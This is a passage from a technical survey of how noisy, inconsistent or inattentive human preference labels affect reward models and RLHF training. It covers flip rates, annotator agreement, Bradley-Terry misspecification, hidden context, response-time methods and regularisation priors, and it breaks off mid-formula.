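In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) observed this shrinkage in reward models trained on HH-RLHF, the chatbot preference dataset described earlier, after reversing a random share of the labels. The average score gap between chosen and rejected replies fell by half at a flip rate of 16% in a model with 86 million parameters, and at 33% in one with 2 billion. A flip rate of 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, because accuracy depends on which reply scores higher, not by how much.

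Wu then used the corrupted models for best-of-n sampling. The benefit shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50% the selected replies were no better than random ones. But the score each corrupted model gave its own selection kept rising with n, so a developer who watched only that score would not have noticed the problem.

### Why disagreement is not an error rate

Nobody can observe ε directly, because there is no record of the choice that should have been made. Most published figures instead measure how often two people agree. Two careful people who choose independently under the Bradley-Terry model agree with probability

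p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two people who choose independently agree 61% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 79% when it is 2. If each person's choice is also flipped independently with probability ε, their agreement falls to ½ + 2(1 − 2ε)²(p − ½)², where p is the probability that a person picks the higher-reward option before any flip.

An agreement rate of 71%, which is typical of recent datasets, is therefore consistent with very different error rates. There may be no errors if every pair has a reward gap of about 1.5, in which case the labels are as good as the model allows. The same agreement rate can also occur when every pair has an obviously better output but 18% of the labels are flipped.

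Companies face the same ambiguity when they check annotators against an expert. In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, the annotator and the expert agree with probability ½ + 2η(p − ½)(p_e − ½), where p_e is the probability that the expert chooses the first output. When p is near one half, η makes almost no difference, so careful and careless annotators agree with the expert about equally often. In three of the four datasets they examined, preference models rated most pairs as nearly even. Even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator to reliably tell careful annotators from careless ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend showing annotators some pairs twice instead of checking them against an expert, since a careful person should usually give the same answer again.

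People can also disagree because they want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses, unless all of them had at most a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

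They then read samples of these pairs to find out why people had disagreed, often noting several causes for one pair. Response length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, and an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%. Factual mistakes and other faults in the responses contributed in only 14% and 24%. For most of these pairs, treating the minority's answer as an error would discard a genuine preference.

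Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that how much of the disagreement is error depends on the task. If two people count the words in a document and get different totals, at least one is wrong, but if they disagree about whether a text is sexist, both may have answered accurately because they draw on their own experience. Strict instructions can force agreement but sometimes make the labels less meaningful. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers classifying television violence reached high agreement but found *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

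They also advise against raw agreement percentages, because people who guess will agree some of the time. The usual correction is a kappa statistic, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa doesn't separate errors from differences in taste.

### Measured rates

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) includes an influential collection of older figures, in which the share of noisy preferences ranges from 20 to 40%. "Noisy" here means contrary to a ground truth such as an expert's judgement, but the standard used differs from figure to figure.

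The reported noise rate for people is 19 to 37% on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. This range matches how often two human judges disagreed in the original MT-Bench study, which was 19% without ties and 37% with them. The reported rate for reward models is 21 to 27% on Reddit summaries. This is how often the models contradict human labels, so every disagreement is counted as the model's error.

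Figures from 2025 and 2026 are mostly agreement rates, and come from a wide range of tasks.

- For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI asked professionals to compare pieces of work from their own occupation without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.
- In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports.
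- *TaP* (2025) covers 300 pairs of responses from two language models.
- In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators judged each sample and had four possible answers instead of two.
- For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged responses to their own past questions to ChatGPT, and judged them again three days later without seeing their first answers.
- Wu asked 50 people to judge pairs from HH-RLHF and compared their choices with the labels already in the dataset.

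| Work | Whose choices are compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *TaP* | Annotators with each other | nearly 80% |
| *GDPval* | Experts with each other | 71% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Experts with each other | 71% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Each person with their own earlier choice | 68% |
| *SocialArena* | Annotators with each other, four options | 57% |
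| Wu | New participants with existing labels | 56% |

The SocialArena figure follows from its reported answers, in which all three annotators agreed on 39% of samples and two of the three agreed on another 53%. It is much lower than the 71% for research reports, but SocialArena has four options, so guessing produces only 25% agreement instead of 50%. After correction for chance, agreement is about 0.42 for SocialArena and 0.43 for the reports. Agreement on the reports was higher for law (0.50) than for the arts (0.35), as one would expect if taste explains part of the disagreement.

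Experts in GDPval spent an hour per comparison and still disagreed on 29% of them, which suggests that haste is not the main problem. Differences between people don't explain everything either, since participants in the memory study often disagreed with themselves. They favoured the same response again in 74% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. This test was small, with 75 pairs, and it counted a change to "about the same" as disagreement.

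Estimates of the noise rate in HH-RLHF range from 25% to 44%, depending on how noise is measured. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite a rate of 25 to 30%. The dataset's own researchers disagreed with its annotators on 37% of pairs, and Wu's participants disagreed with the labels on 44%. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimate 39% using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong.

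With the same program, Pan and colleagues estimate noise at 4% for HelpSteer and 48% for SHP, a dataset of preferences between Reddit comments. These numbers do not translate directly into flip rates, because the program checked responses one at a time. In HH-RLHF, "rejected" means only that another reply was better, so a good reply can carry that label without any mistake by the annotator.

### Answers without a settled preference

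To find out how often people lack a stable view, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. They used two datasets with ratings on scales up to 100. In PRISM, people rate chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is. A program identified prompts with similar meanings, and the researchers called one person's scores for similar prompts inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

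| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs of ratings | Rate for the median annotator |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (36%) | 37% |

The median PRISM annotator's inconsistency rate was far higher than the overall rate, presumably because the people who contributed most of the similar pairs were more consistent than the rest.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and reply were identical each time. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes. In one, a person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. Because the researchers selected these cases for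 their inconsistency, the proportions describe the causes of inconsistency, not how common non-attitudes are.

Wording had similar effects in PluriHarms. When two prompts had the same meaning, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but a score of 0 to the same request phrased differently.

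In PluriHarms, these inconsistencies skewed the average rather than largely cancelling out, as symmetric noise would. Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a company could not use them to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

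The remaining annotators were not necessarily right. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could account for part of the link between consistency and high scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. Their rates come from numerical scores, which people find harder to give consistently than choices between two outputs. The researchers accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

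In Wu's study, participants chose between two replies and then had to explain their choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One person had preferred an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" although it was factually wrong. The page did not show the two replies side by side, so participants may have missed some swaps because they remembered the unfamiliar text poorly. Either way, asking annotators to justify their choices is a weak check on whether they had a preference.

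### How noise affects the trained policy

Gao, Alon and Metzler measured how noise affects a finished system by adding known amounts of it. For each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a dialogue, they trained T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter language model from Google, on human preferences. This served as the gold reward model, which stands in for the true human reward. The policy, T5-Large, has 770 million parameters and generated eight outputs for each prompt. The researchers grouped these into four pairs and labelled the pairs in three ways.

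- Random noise reversed the gold model's preference with a fixed probability.
- Stochastic noise chose the first output with probability σ(Δ/T). This is the Bradley-Terry model with an adjustable temperature T, and a higher T makes the choices more random.
- Gaussian noise added a random error from a bell curve to each gold reward before comparing the two.

For each kind of noise, they adjusted the settings to produce rates from 5 to 50%, counting every label that disagreed with the gold model's ranking as noise. By this definition, ordinary Bradley-Terry randomness alone produces a lot of noise. At T = 1, interpolating between their settings gives a rate of about 21% for the summaries and 29% for the dialogues. Both are within the 20 to 40% they report for real datasets, so such rates can occur without anyone making a mistake.

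The policy was trained with DPO on each set of labels and scored by its win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold model preferred its output to the starting model's. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. At 45% noise the win rate was still above 50%, so training still helped. It did harm only when the labels were completely random. The three kinds of noise had similar effects at the same rate.

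The flip formula may explain why the decline is slow at first and then steep. Near a tie, a label with a 10% flip rate is worth 64% of a clean one. This falls to 16% at a flip rate of 30%, 4% at 40% and 1% at 45%. The summarisation data had about 93,000 training entries with four pairs each, so even at 1% of their value, the labels are equivalent to several thousand clean ones.

Strengthening the KL penalty, a standard safeguard that keeps the policy close to its starting point, did not offset the noise and sometimes made the results worse. Increasing dropout, another standard safeguard, which switches off random parts of the network during training, clearly reduced the win rate. Neither method distinguishes right labels from wrong ones, so both may limit what the policy learns from right labels as well as wrong ones.

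Discarding uncertain pairs worked better. Gao and colleagues kept a pair only if the Bradley-Terry probability of the better output exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, equivalent to a reward gap of about 1.4, removed more than half of the pairs but raised the win rate at every level of stochastic and Gaussian noise. These kinds of noise mostly affect close pairs, so removing close pairs removes many wrong labels. Filtering did not help with random noise, which affects all pairs equally, and a threshold of 0.99 left too little data. The gains are probably an upper limit, because the filter used the gold reward model, which no developer has, and a real filter would have to estimate the gap.

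Im and Li arrive at a similar sample-size formula from a theory of how DPO and related methods behave after a limited amount of training. They assume that prompts fall into two groups, each with its own correct answer, and that the language model represents each group as a cluster of points on a sphere. If c measures how tight the clusters are, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as

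1 / [c²(1 − 2ε)²],

leaving out logarithms. With enough labels and sufficiently separate clusters, the error rate on new prompts is at most proportional to exp(−dc² / [5(2 + c)]), where d is the number of features. With 512 features, the exponential is about 0.06 for c = ¼ and 10⁻¹⁵ for c = 1. The flip rate does not appear in this bound, so in well-separated data a higher flip rate increases the number of labels required but not the guaranteed error rate.

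Their experiments agree with this. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on statements that did or did not express a particular attitude, and reversed up to half of the labels. The model stayed accurate at higher flip rates for an attitude where it represented the two groups of statements as far apart (a distance of 18.3) than for one where they were closer (5.1). Meta's instruction-trained version of the model separated the groups more widely and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model separated them less and tolerated less noise. However, the tasks were much simpler than judging open-ended text, because every prompt had the same two possible answers.

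### When the errors fall on particular pairs

Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold when some labels are more likely to be wrong than others, if the average flip rate replaces ε. Gao and colleagues found that the kind of noise hardly mattered, which seems to support this, but no pair in their experiment was more likely to get a wrong label than a right one. The average can be misleading when errors are frequent enough to reverse the majority on some pairs.

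Wu tested such a case by reversing 30% of the HH-RLHF labels in two ways. Reversing the labels of the clearest pairs did little damage to the reward model, but reversing those of the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, reversing the closest pairs changed which reply scored higher in 40% of cases, compared with 44% for completely random labels. Human labeling errors are unlikely to be this severe, because the test made every label in the targeted group wrong.

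Li and colleagues found a more mixed pattern with simulated robots. They trained policies with a method designed to filter out random flips, but reversed the labels of the pairs to which the current reward model gave the most similar scores. At a noise rate of 30%, a running robot's final reward was 182 with these flips, compared with 473 with random ones. A walking robot scored higher with these flips (498) than with random ones (363), although results varied widely between runs.

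Errors on clips that looked alike were often less harmful. At a noise rate of 40%, the running robot reached 270 when the errors fell on clips with similar movements, but only 2 when they fell on clips with similar scores. In another test, a small AI model compared images of a pole balancing on a cart and got 46% of the comparisons wrong. A policy trained on its labels learned the task, while one trained with the same rate of random flips failed completely. Most of the AI model's errors involved nearly identical images, whose true rewards were nearly the same. Clips that get similar scores from a half-trained reward model may have different true rewards, because the model may not yet have learned what distinguishes them.

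## What more comparisons cannot reveal

More data of the same kind can bring an imprecise estimate closer to the truth, but it cannot settle the value of a quantity that is not identifiable, meaning that several values would remain possible even with unlimited data. For example, careful surveying can measure the area of a rectangular field accurately, but the length cannot be worked out from the area alone, because a field of 20 by 30 metres has the same area as one of 10 by 60.

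Small samples and randomly flipped labels make estimates of reward gaps imprecise, and more comparisons reduce this error. No number of comparisons can reveal the zero point of the reward scale, but this is harmless because only gaps matter. More comparisons may also be unable to reveal how much better an output is when people tend to overlook the difference, or how much it is worth on average to people who want different things. These two limits have worse consequences than the missing zero point.

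### Close pairs and hidden differences

People may split almost evenly between two outputs because the outputs are about equally good. They may also do so because one is much better in a way that is hard to notice, for instance when the other is fluent but contains a subtle error. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes both cases with one formula for the log-odds of a choice, which under Bradley-Terry would simply equal the gap Δ:

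log[q / (1 − q)] = η + βΔ.

Here q is the probability that a person chooses the first output, and Δ is the true gap, which the person would see after taking in everything relevant. The attention multiplier β ≥ 0 sets how much that gap affects the choice. (It is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty.) The default η is a pull towards one output for reasons other than quality, such as its position on the screen or its formatting.

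The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. If each unit of information takes effort κ, the best trade-off gives choices of this form with β = 1/κ. Xing uses the theory to motivate the model but does not claim to derive labellers' behaviour from it.

Suppose there is no default. A gap of 0.2 with β = 1 and a gap of 4 with β = 0.05 both give log-odds of 0.2, so in both cases the better output wins 55% of the time and a Bradley-Terry fit estimates a gap of 0.2. Even a million more labels would only make the 55% figure more precise. If there is a default, and η is −0.3 for the pair with the hidden gap of 4, the log-odds fall to −0.1 and the better output wins only 47.5% of the time. With enough labels, the majority vote will then almost certainly favor the worse output.

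Xing proves more generally that, for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed win rates exactly. Using a larger network cannot determine which of these explanations is correct, and a prior belief about the rewards favors one only by assumption. If there are no defaults, the majority in each pair prefers the option with the higher reward, but the sizes of the reward gaps remain unknown.

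### What low attention costs

Low attention can make labels much less informative, even when β is known and there is no default. The Fisher information of a label about Δ is then β²q(1 − q). Under Bradley-Terry, labels are most informative when the pair is tied, but at β = 0.1 even these labels carry only 1% of the information they would carry at full attention.

The same factor appears in a lower bound on the number of labels. To tell a gap of δ from a gap of −δ with an error probability of at most α, any method needs at least

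4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

labels. With δ = 1, β = 0.1 and a 5% risk of error, this is 324, and a simple majority vote would take about 1,100. At full attention about 10 votes are enough.

Choosing the questions well does not solve the problem. Xing also gives a lower bound on the number of labels needed to pick the right reward function from a list of candidates, even when each question is chosen in light of earlier answers. Suppose the list has 1,024 candidates, every gap is 1 or −1, and the method must be right 90% of the time. It then needs at least 12 labels at β = 1 and about 1,110 at β = 0.1. A good method can choose pairs that people judge attentively, but the pairs that matter may be those with subtle errors. Xing suggests helping people evaluate instead, for example by showing them a debate between AI systems about the answers. This helps to the extent that it raises β on the pairs with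 subtle errors.

### When no single reward fits

Attention usually differs from pair to pair, and this can leave win rates that no reward function reproduces. If every output has one reward, the gaps around any closed loop must cancel:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

Xing shows that some set of rewards reproduces all the log-odds if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of compared outputs. This condition holds if attention is the same for every pair, because β then only stretches the scale. It also holds if the defaults behave like a score, as when people favour a familiar format to the same degree in every comparison. The fitted reward then includes a bonus for the format, which checking the cycles would not reveal.

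Xing's main example has three outputs with true rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. It has no defaults, but attention varies.

| Pair | True gap | Attention β | Log-odds | Better output wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

Most labels favor the better output in every pair, with log-odds of 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C. No rewards fit these log-odds exactly, because the Bradley-Terry model treats log-odds as differences in reward, and the first two would put A ahead of C by 2.4 instead of 0.4. With unlimited labels spread equally over the three pairs, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A a reward of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0. It ranks B first, although A is the best output.

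### What a misspecified fit converges to

The reversal follows from what maximum likelihood does when the Bradley-Terry assumption is false. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that with unlimited data the fit minimises

Σ w_ij · KL( q_ij ‖ σ(r_i − r_j) ),

where q_ij is the true win rate of output i over output j, w_ij is the share of comparisons that involve this pair, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted win rate. The result is the closest Bradley-Terry model to the data, with closeness weighted by how often people saw each pair.

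At the minimum of the loss, each output's average predicted win rate over its comparisons equals its actual one. In Xing's example, A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 64% because it does so well against C. The fitted rewards depend on how often each pair is compared. If half the comparisons are between A and B, 40% between A and C, and only 10% between B and C, the same pairwise win rates give fitted rewards of 0.68 for A and 0.49 for B, which is the right order.

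Pukdee and colleagues observed this convergence on two artificial datasets with the same closest Bradley-Terry model. One dataset followed that model exactly and the other did not. As the number of labels increased from 128 to 131,072, the fitted rewards approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the dataset that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the other. A developer could not tell from the convergence of the rewards that the predictions were still wrong.

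They also say that the assumption holds when, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected outputs are statistically independent. The assumption is therefore doubtful for datasets in which someone produces the better response by editing the worse one.

### Pooling people who want different things

Besides attention, a reward model's input can lack other information that affects people's choices, such as who is judging. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call all such missing information hidden context. They proved that if every pair is equally likely to be compared, the fitted reward ranks outputs by their Borda count, a score used in voting. An output's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative.

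The random alternative must be drawn from some distribution, so the ranking depends on which comparisons people are asked to make. For example, a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants might have two groups of users and three possible responses.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | Tips for campus visits | Explanation of a grant | Bare link to the aid office |
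| 40% of users | Explanation of a grant | Bare link to the aid office | Tips for campus visits |

The tips beat the explanation 60% of the time. They also beat the link 60% of the time, while the explanation always beats the link. If the two responses in each comparison come independently from one pool, the explanation ranks above the tips exactly when the link makes up more than 20% of that pool, so the ranking can flip without any change in people's values.

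*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models often produce many variants of one answer and few of another, so the mix of responses in the pool depends on how developers sampled and filtered them. Adding near-copies of one response can change the rewards of the others.

Comparisons also lose the strength of people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose that including this information lowers the reward by 1 for 80% of users and raises it by 5 for the other 20%. The average effect is +0.2, so a chatbot that aims to do the most good on average should include it. But even if everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model, only 41% of choices favour including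 it. The percentage would be the same if including it lowered the reward by 0.35 for everyone.

There is a proof that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited labels. An important exception is when the hidden context acts like well-behaved random noise that is independent and equally spread for every output. This is roughly true of slips and moods, but not of differences in need, such as when a fifth of users badly need a grant. The average may also be the wrong goal, because it gives a lot of weight to whoever holds the most extreme views.

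### Cycles in real votes

Pooling people's comparisons can also create cycles. Suppose a third of people rank three outputs A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C and two-thirds C to A. The log-odds around this cycle add up to 2.1, while Bradley-Terry requires them to add up to zero, so a fit to equally frequent pairs gives all three outputs the same reward. A single person can have cyclic preferences too, because they may judge different pairs by different qualities, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes.

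Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the total squared size of the log-odds unexplained. Sampling noise alone would produce some misfit, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from those scores. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them.

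A single scale therefore describes these votes closely but not exactly. The best scores lose an estimated 0.0013 bits of information per vote, roughly corrected for noise. The evidence against a single scale weakens if ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). It also does not show that attention is the cause, because the votes pool many people and prompts, and pooling either could create cycles.

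### Collecting more than a single choice

One remedy is to ask the same person about the same pair several times. In the grant example, repeated questions would show that some users choose the information 99% of the time and others 27%, which a single answer from each user cannot show. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repeats are needed to rank outputs by average utility. Because unanimous answers make the maximum likelihood estimate infinite, Aiyer and Shao estimate a person's utility gap between two outputs from W wins in d repeats as H_W − H_(d−W), where H_k = 1 + ½ + … + 1/k. The bias of this estimate shrinks exponentially with d, so the number of repeats needs to grow only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between outputs. No method can improve on this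 by more than a constant factor.

This estimate can require many answers from each user. In the grant example, its expected value has the right sign only once each user has given about 40 answers, because measuring a gap of 5 takes many repeats. Another of their methods randomises the number of repeats and needs only a constant number on average, but it must be able to ask for more. In an early Chatbot Arena dataset, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. The theory also assumes that everyone has the same known β and that repeated answers are independent, although people may remember what they said. Repeats reveal only βΔ for each person, so they cannot reveal a flaw that the person overlooks every time.

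Asking how strongly people prefer an output takes less effort. In the grant example, most users could mark a slight preference and the rest a strong one. This works if people use the scale the same way and developers keep the answers instead of reducing them to plain choices. It does not help with differences people don't notice.

Response times may provide similar information without an extra question. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence for the preferred option builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold b and the person decides. It builds up faster when the difference in utility, v, is larger. The model predicts a choice probability of σ(2bv), which has the Bradley-Terry form, and also predicts that stronger preferences lead to faster decisions. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses this link to train reward models on the strength of preferences as well as their direction.

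*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and response times together identify the average utility difference, even if each anonymous person answers only once. The method counts each choice as +1 or −1 and multiplies it by a weight that is large for fast decisions and close to zero for slow ones. The average of these products approaches the average utility difference. On 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, the method's estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the target, where 1 means the same direction. The Bradley-Terry fit levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, which left little room for improvement on these data.

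The proof requires everyone to have the same threshold, because otherwise a cautious person could look like an undecided one. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, and when the texts are long, people spend much of that time reading.

Xing tested the link between response time and the size of a difference on 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. A response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, and a choice only 0.0001. Eye-tracking also showed something like a default, since an extra second looking at a bar went with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it. Xing hopes that response times will separate near-ties from large differences that people failed to notice. The experiment is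 weak evidence for this because both bars were in plain view. Under the drift-diffusion model, an overlooked error does not speed up a decision, so the response time should look like that of a tie.

Developers can also record who gave each label. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) reports that even minimal information about annotators improves the result, and that full feedback from every type of user is enough to learn the policy with the best average reward. But it also proves that no loss function for training the policy directly, as DPO does, can both reach that policy given unlimited data and use the data efficiently. If nobody recorded users' types, pairwise choices cannot reveal them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying them takes rankings of at least three responses.

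A reward model can still flag outputs on which hidden context seems to matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that return a range of rewards for each output instead of one number. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. People can use the range to see that the labels conflict, but they still have to decide whose standard should prevail.

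Another option is to drop the forced choice. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, a majority approved at least two responses, which would have been hidden if participants had only picked the best one. The 79% figure is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than they suggest, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and independent answers at that rate would give two or more majority-approved responses on about 80% of prompts.

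### Changing the model instead of the data

General preference models predict a win rate for each pair without giving every output a reward, so they can represent cycles. Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In rock, paper, scissors, this policy plays each option a third of the time. In Xing's three-output example, it always picks A, which is correct.

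*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best possible average utility and the average utility a method achieves. Nash learning has the lowest distortion possible from choices alone. The standard pipeline does worse, and its distortion has no limit if the compared pairs are not independent draws from the same distribution. But if utilities run from 0 to 1 and the largest difference gives log-odds of 5, the lowest possible distortion is about 2.5, so even Nash learning may achieve only 40% of the best average utility. Nash learning also doesn't correct the win rates, so any default or oversight that has reversed them affects its result too.

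A less drastic approach keeps the simple reward model and tries to make it less sensitive to a wrong assumption. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first train a more flexible model to predict people's choices, then use its predictions on freshly generated pairs to cancel some of the random variation in the training loss. The method requires knowing which policy generated the compared outputs. On HH-RLHF, evaluators favoured its responses over those of standard methods 77 to 81% of the time.

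The improvement comes from lower variance. Ye and colleagues prove that with unlimited data their estimate converges to the same parameters as the ordinary estimate. If those parameters wrongly rank B above A, the method reaches that wrong ranking with fewer labels.

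## Regularisation, priors and pretrained starting points

When there are too few comparisons to determine the reward, the fit needs information beyond the labels. Regularisation supplies it as an assumption, for example that most rewards are moderate or that rewording an answer does not change its quality. This can make a small sample usable, but the fewer the labels, the more the result depends on the assumption.

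### A prior on the reward gap

The simplest such assumption is a prior, a probability distribution for the gap Δ before anyone has seen a label. Take a standard normal prior, which is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. After three wins out of three, the most probable gap is the one that maximises

3 log σ(Δ) − Δ²/2.

The first term is the log-likelihood, and the second is the logarithm of the bell curve without its constant. Setting the slope to zero gives 3(1 − σ(Δ)) = Δ, so Δ = 0.88, which is a win probability of 0.71. The estimate was infinite without the prior. One win out of one now gives an estimate of 0.40, ten out of ten gives 1.63, and a hundred out of a hundred gives 3.36.

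Regularisation biases the estimated reward gaps towards small values. The table shows the estimated gap when the recorded share of wins exactly matches the true win probability.

| True gap | 10 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 2.54 | 2.94 |

Wide gaps shrink most because labels on uneven pairs carry little information, so the prior outweighs them for longer. In the usual large-sample approximation, a normal prior with standard deviation s lowers the average squared error if

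Δ² < 2s² + SE²,

where SE is the standard error without the prior. With s = 1, the bias is worth paying for any gap up to about 1.4, and for wider gaps only while the labels are few. Nobody knows the gap in advance, but a developer can try several values of s and keep the one that best predicts labels left out of the fit. The choice matters a great deal in small samples. With s = 3, three wins out of three give a gap of 2.35 instead of 0.88.

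Underestimating the gaps between rewards is often harmless. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out that a reward model only has to rank outputs correctly to pick the best one. Halving every reward leaves best-of-n sampling unchanged, and in the penalised objective R it has the same effect as doubling β.

However, a prior does not always correct a wrong ranking. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three outputs, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. People compare A with B 1,000 times, but A with C only once. C has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison, and if it does, maximum likelihood puts C infinitely far above A. Standard normal priors on all three rewards reduce C's lead to about 0.18, but a policy that picks the highest score will still pick C.

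### Penalties on the weights

For a linear reward θ·φ(x, y), the corresponding assumption is a normal prior with standard deviation s on each weight. The most probable weights then maximise

ℓ(θ) − ‖θ‖²/(2s²),

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This squared penalty is a standard tool in statistics, and machine learning engineers usually apply it as "weight decay". If the loss is an average over n comparisons, the penalty has to be divided by n as well, so its coefficient should fall as the data grow.

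If z is the difference between two outputs' feature lists, the prior on their reward gap has a standard deviation of s‖z‖, so the penalty assumes that similar outputs have similar rewards. The penalty also gives a finite answer when there are 4,096 weights and only 700 comparisons, but it leaves the weights at zero in any direction in which the compared outputs never differed. In the earlier example, where the comparisons gave no information about false statements, the fitted weight on them is zero instead of −2. The model doesn't reward false statements, but it fails to penalise them.

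Pulling the weights of a pretrained network towards zero can erase what the network has learned. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) instead penalises the squared distance from the starting weights θ₀, with a term of the form (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

### Centring and margins

The Bradley-Terry loss leaves the zero point of the scale free, so a network's scores can drift up or down during training. Centring adds a penalty on this drift. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, minimise

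L_BT + λ · (average reward in the batch)²,

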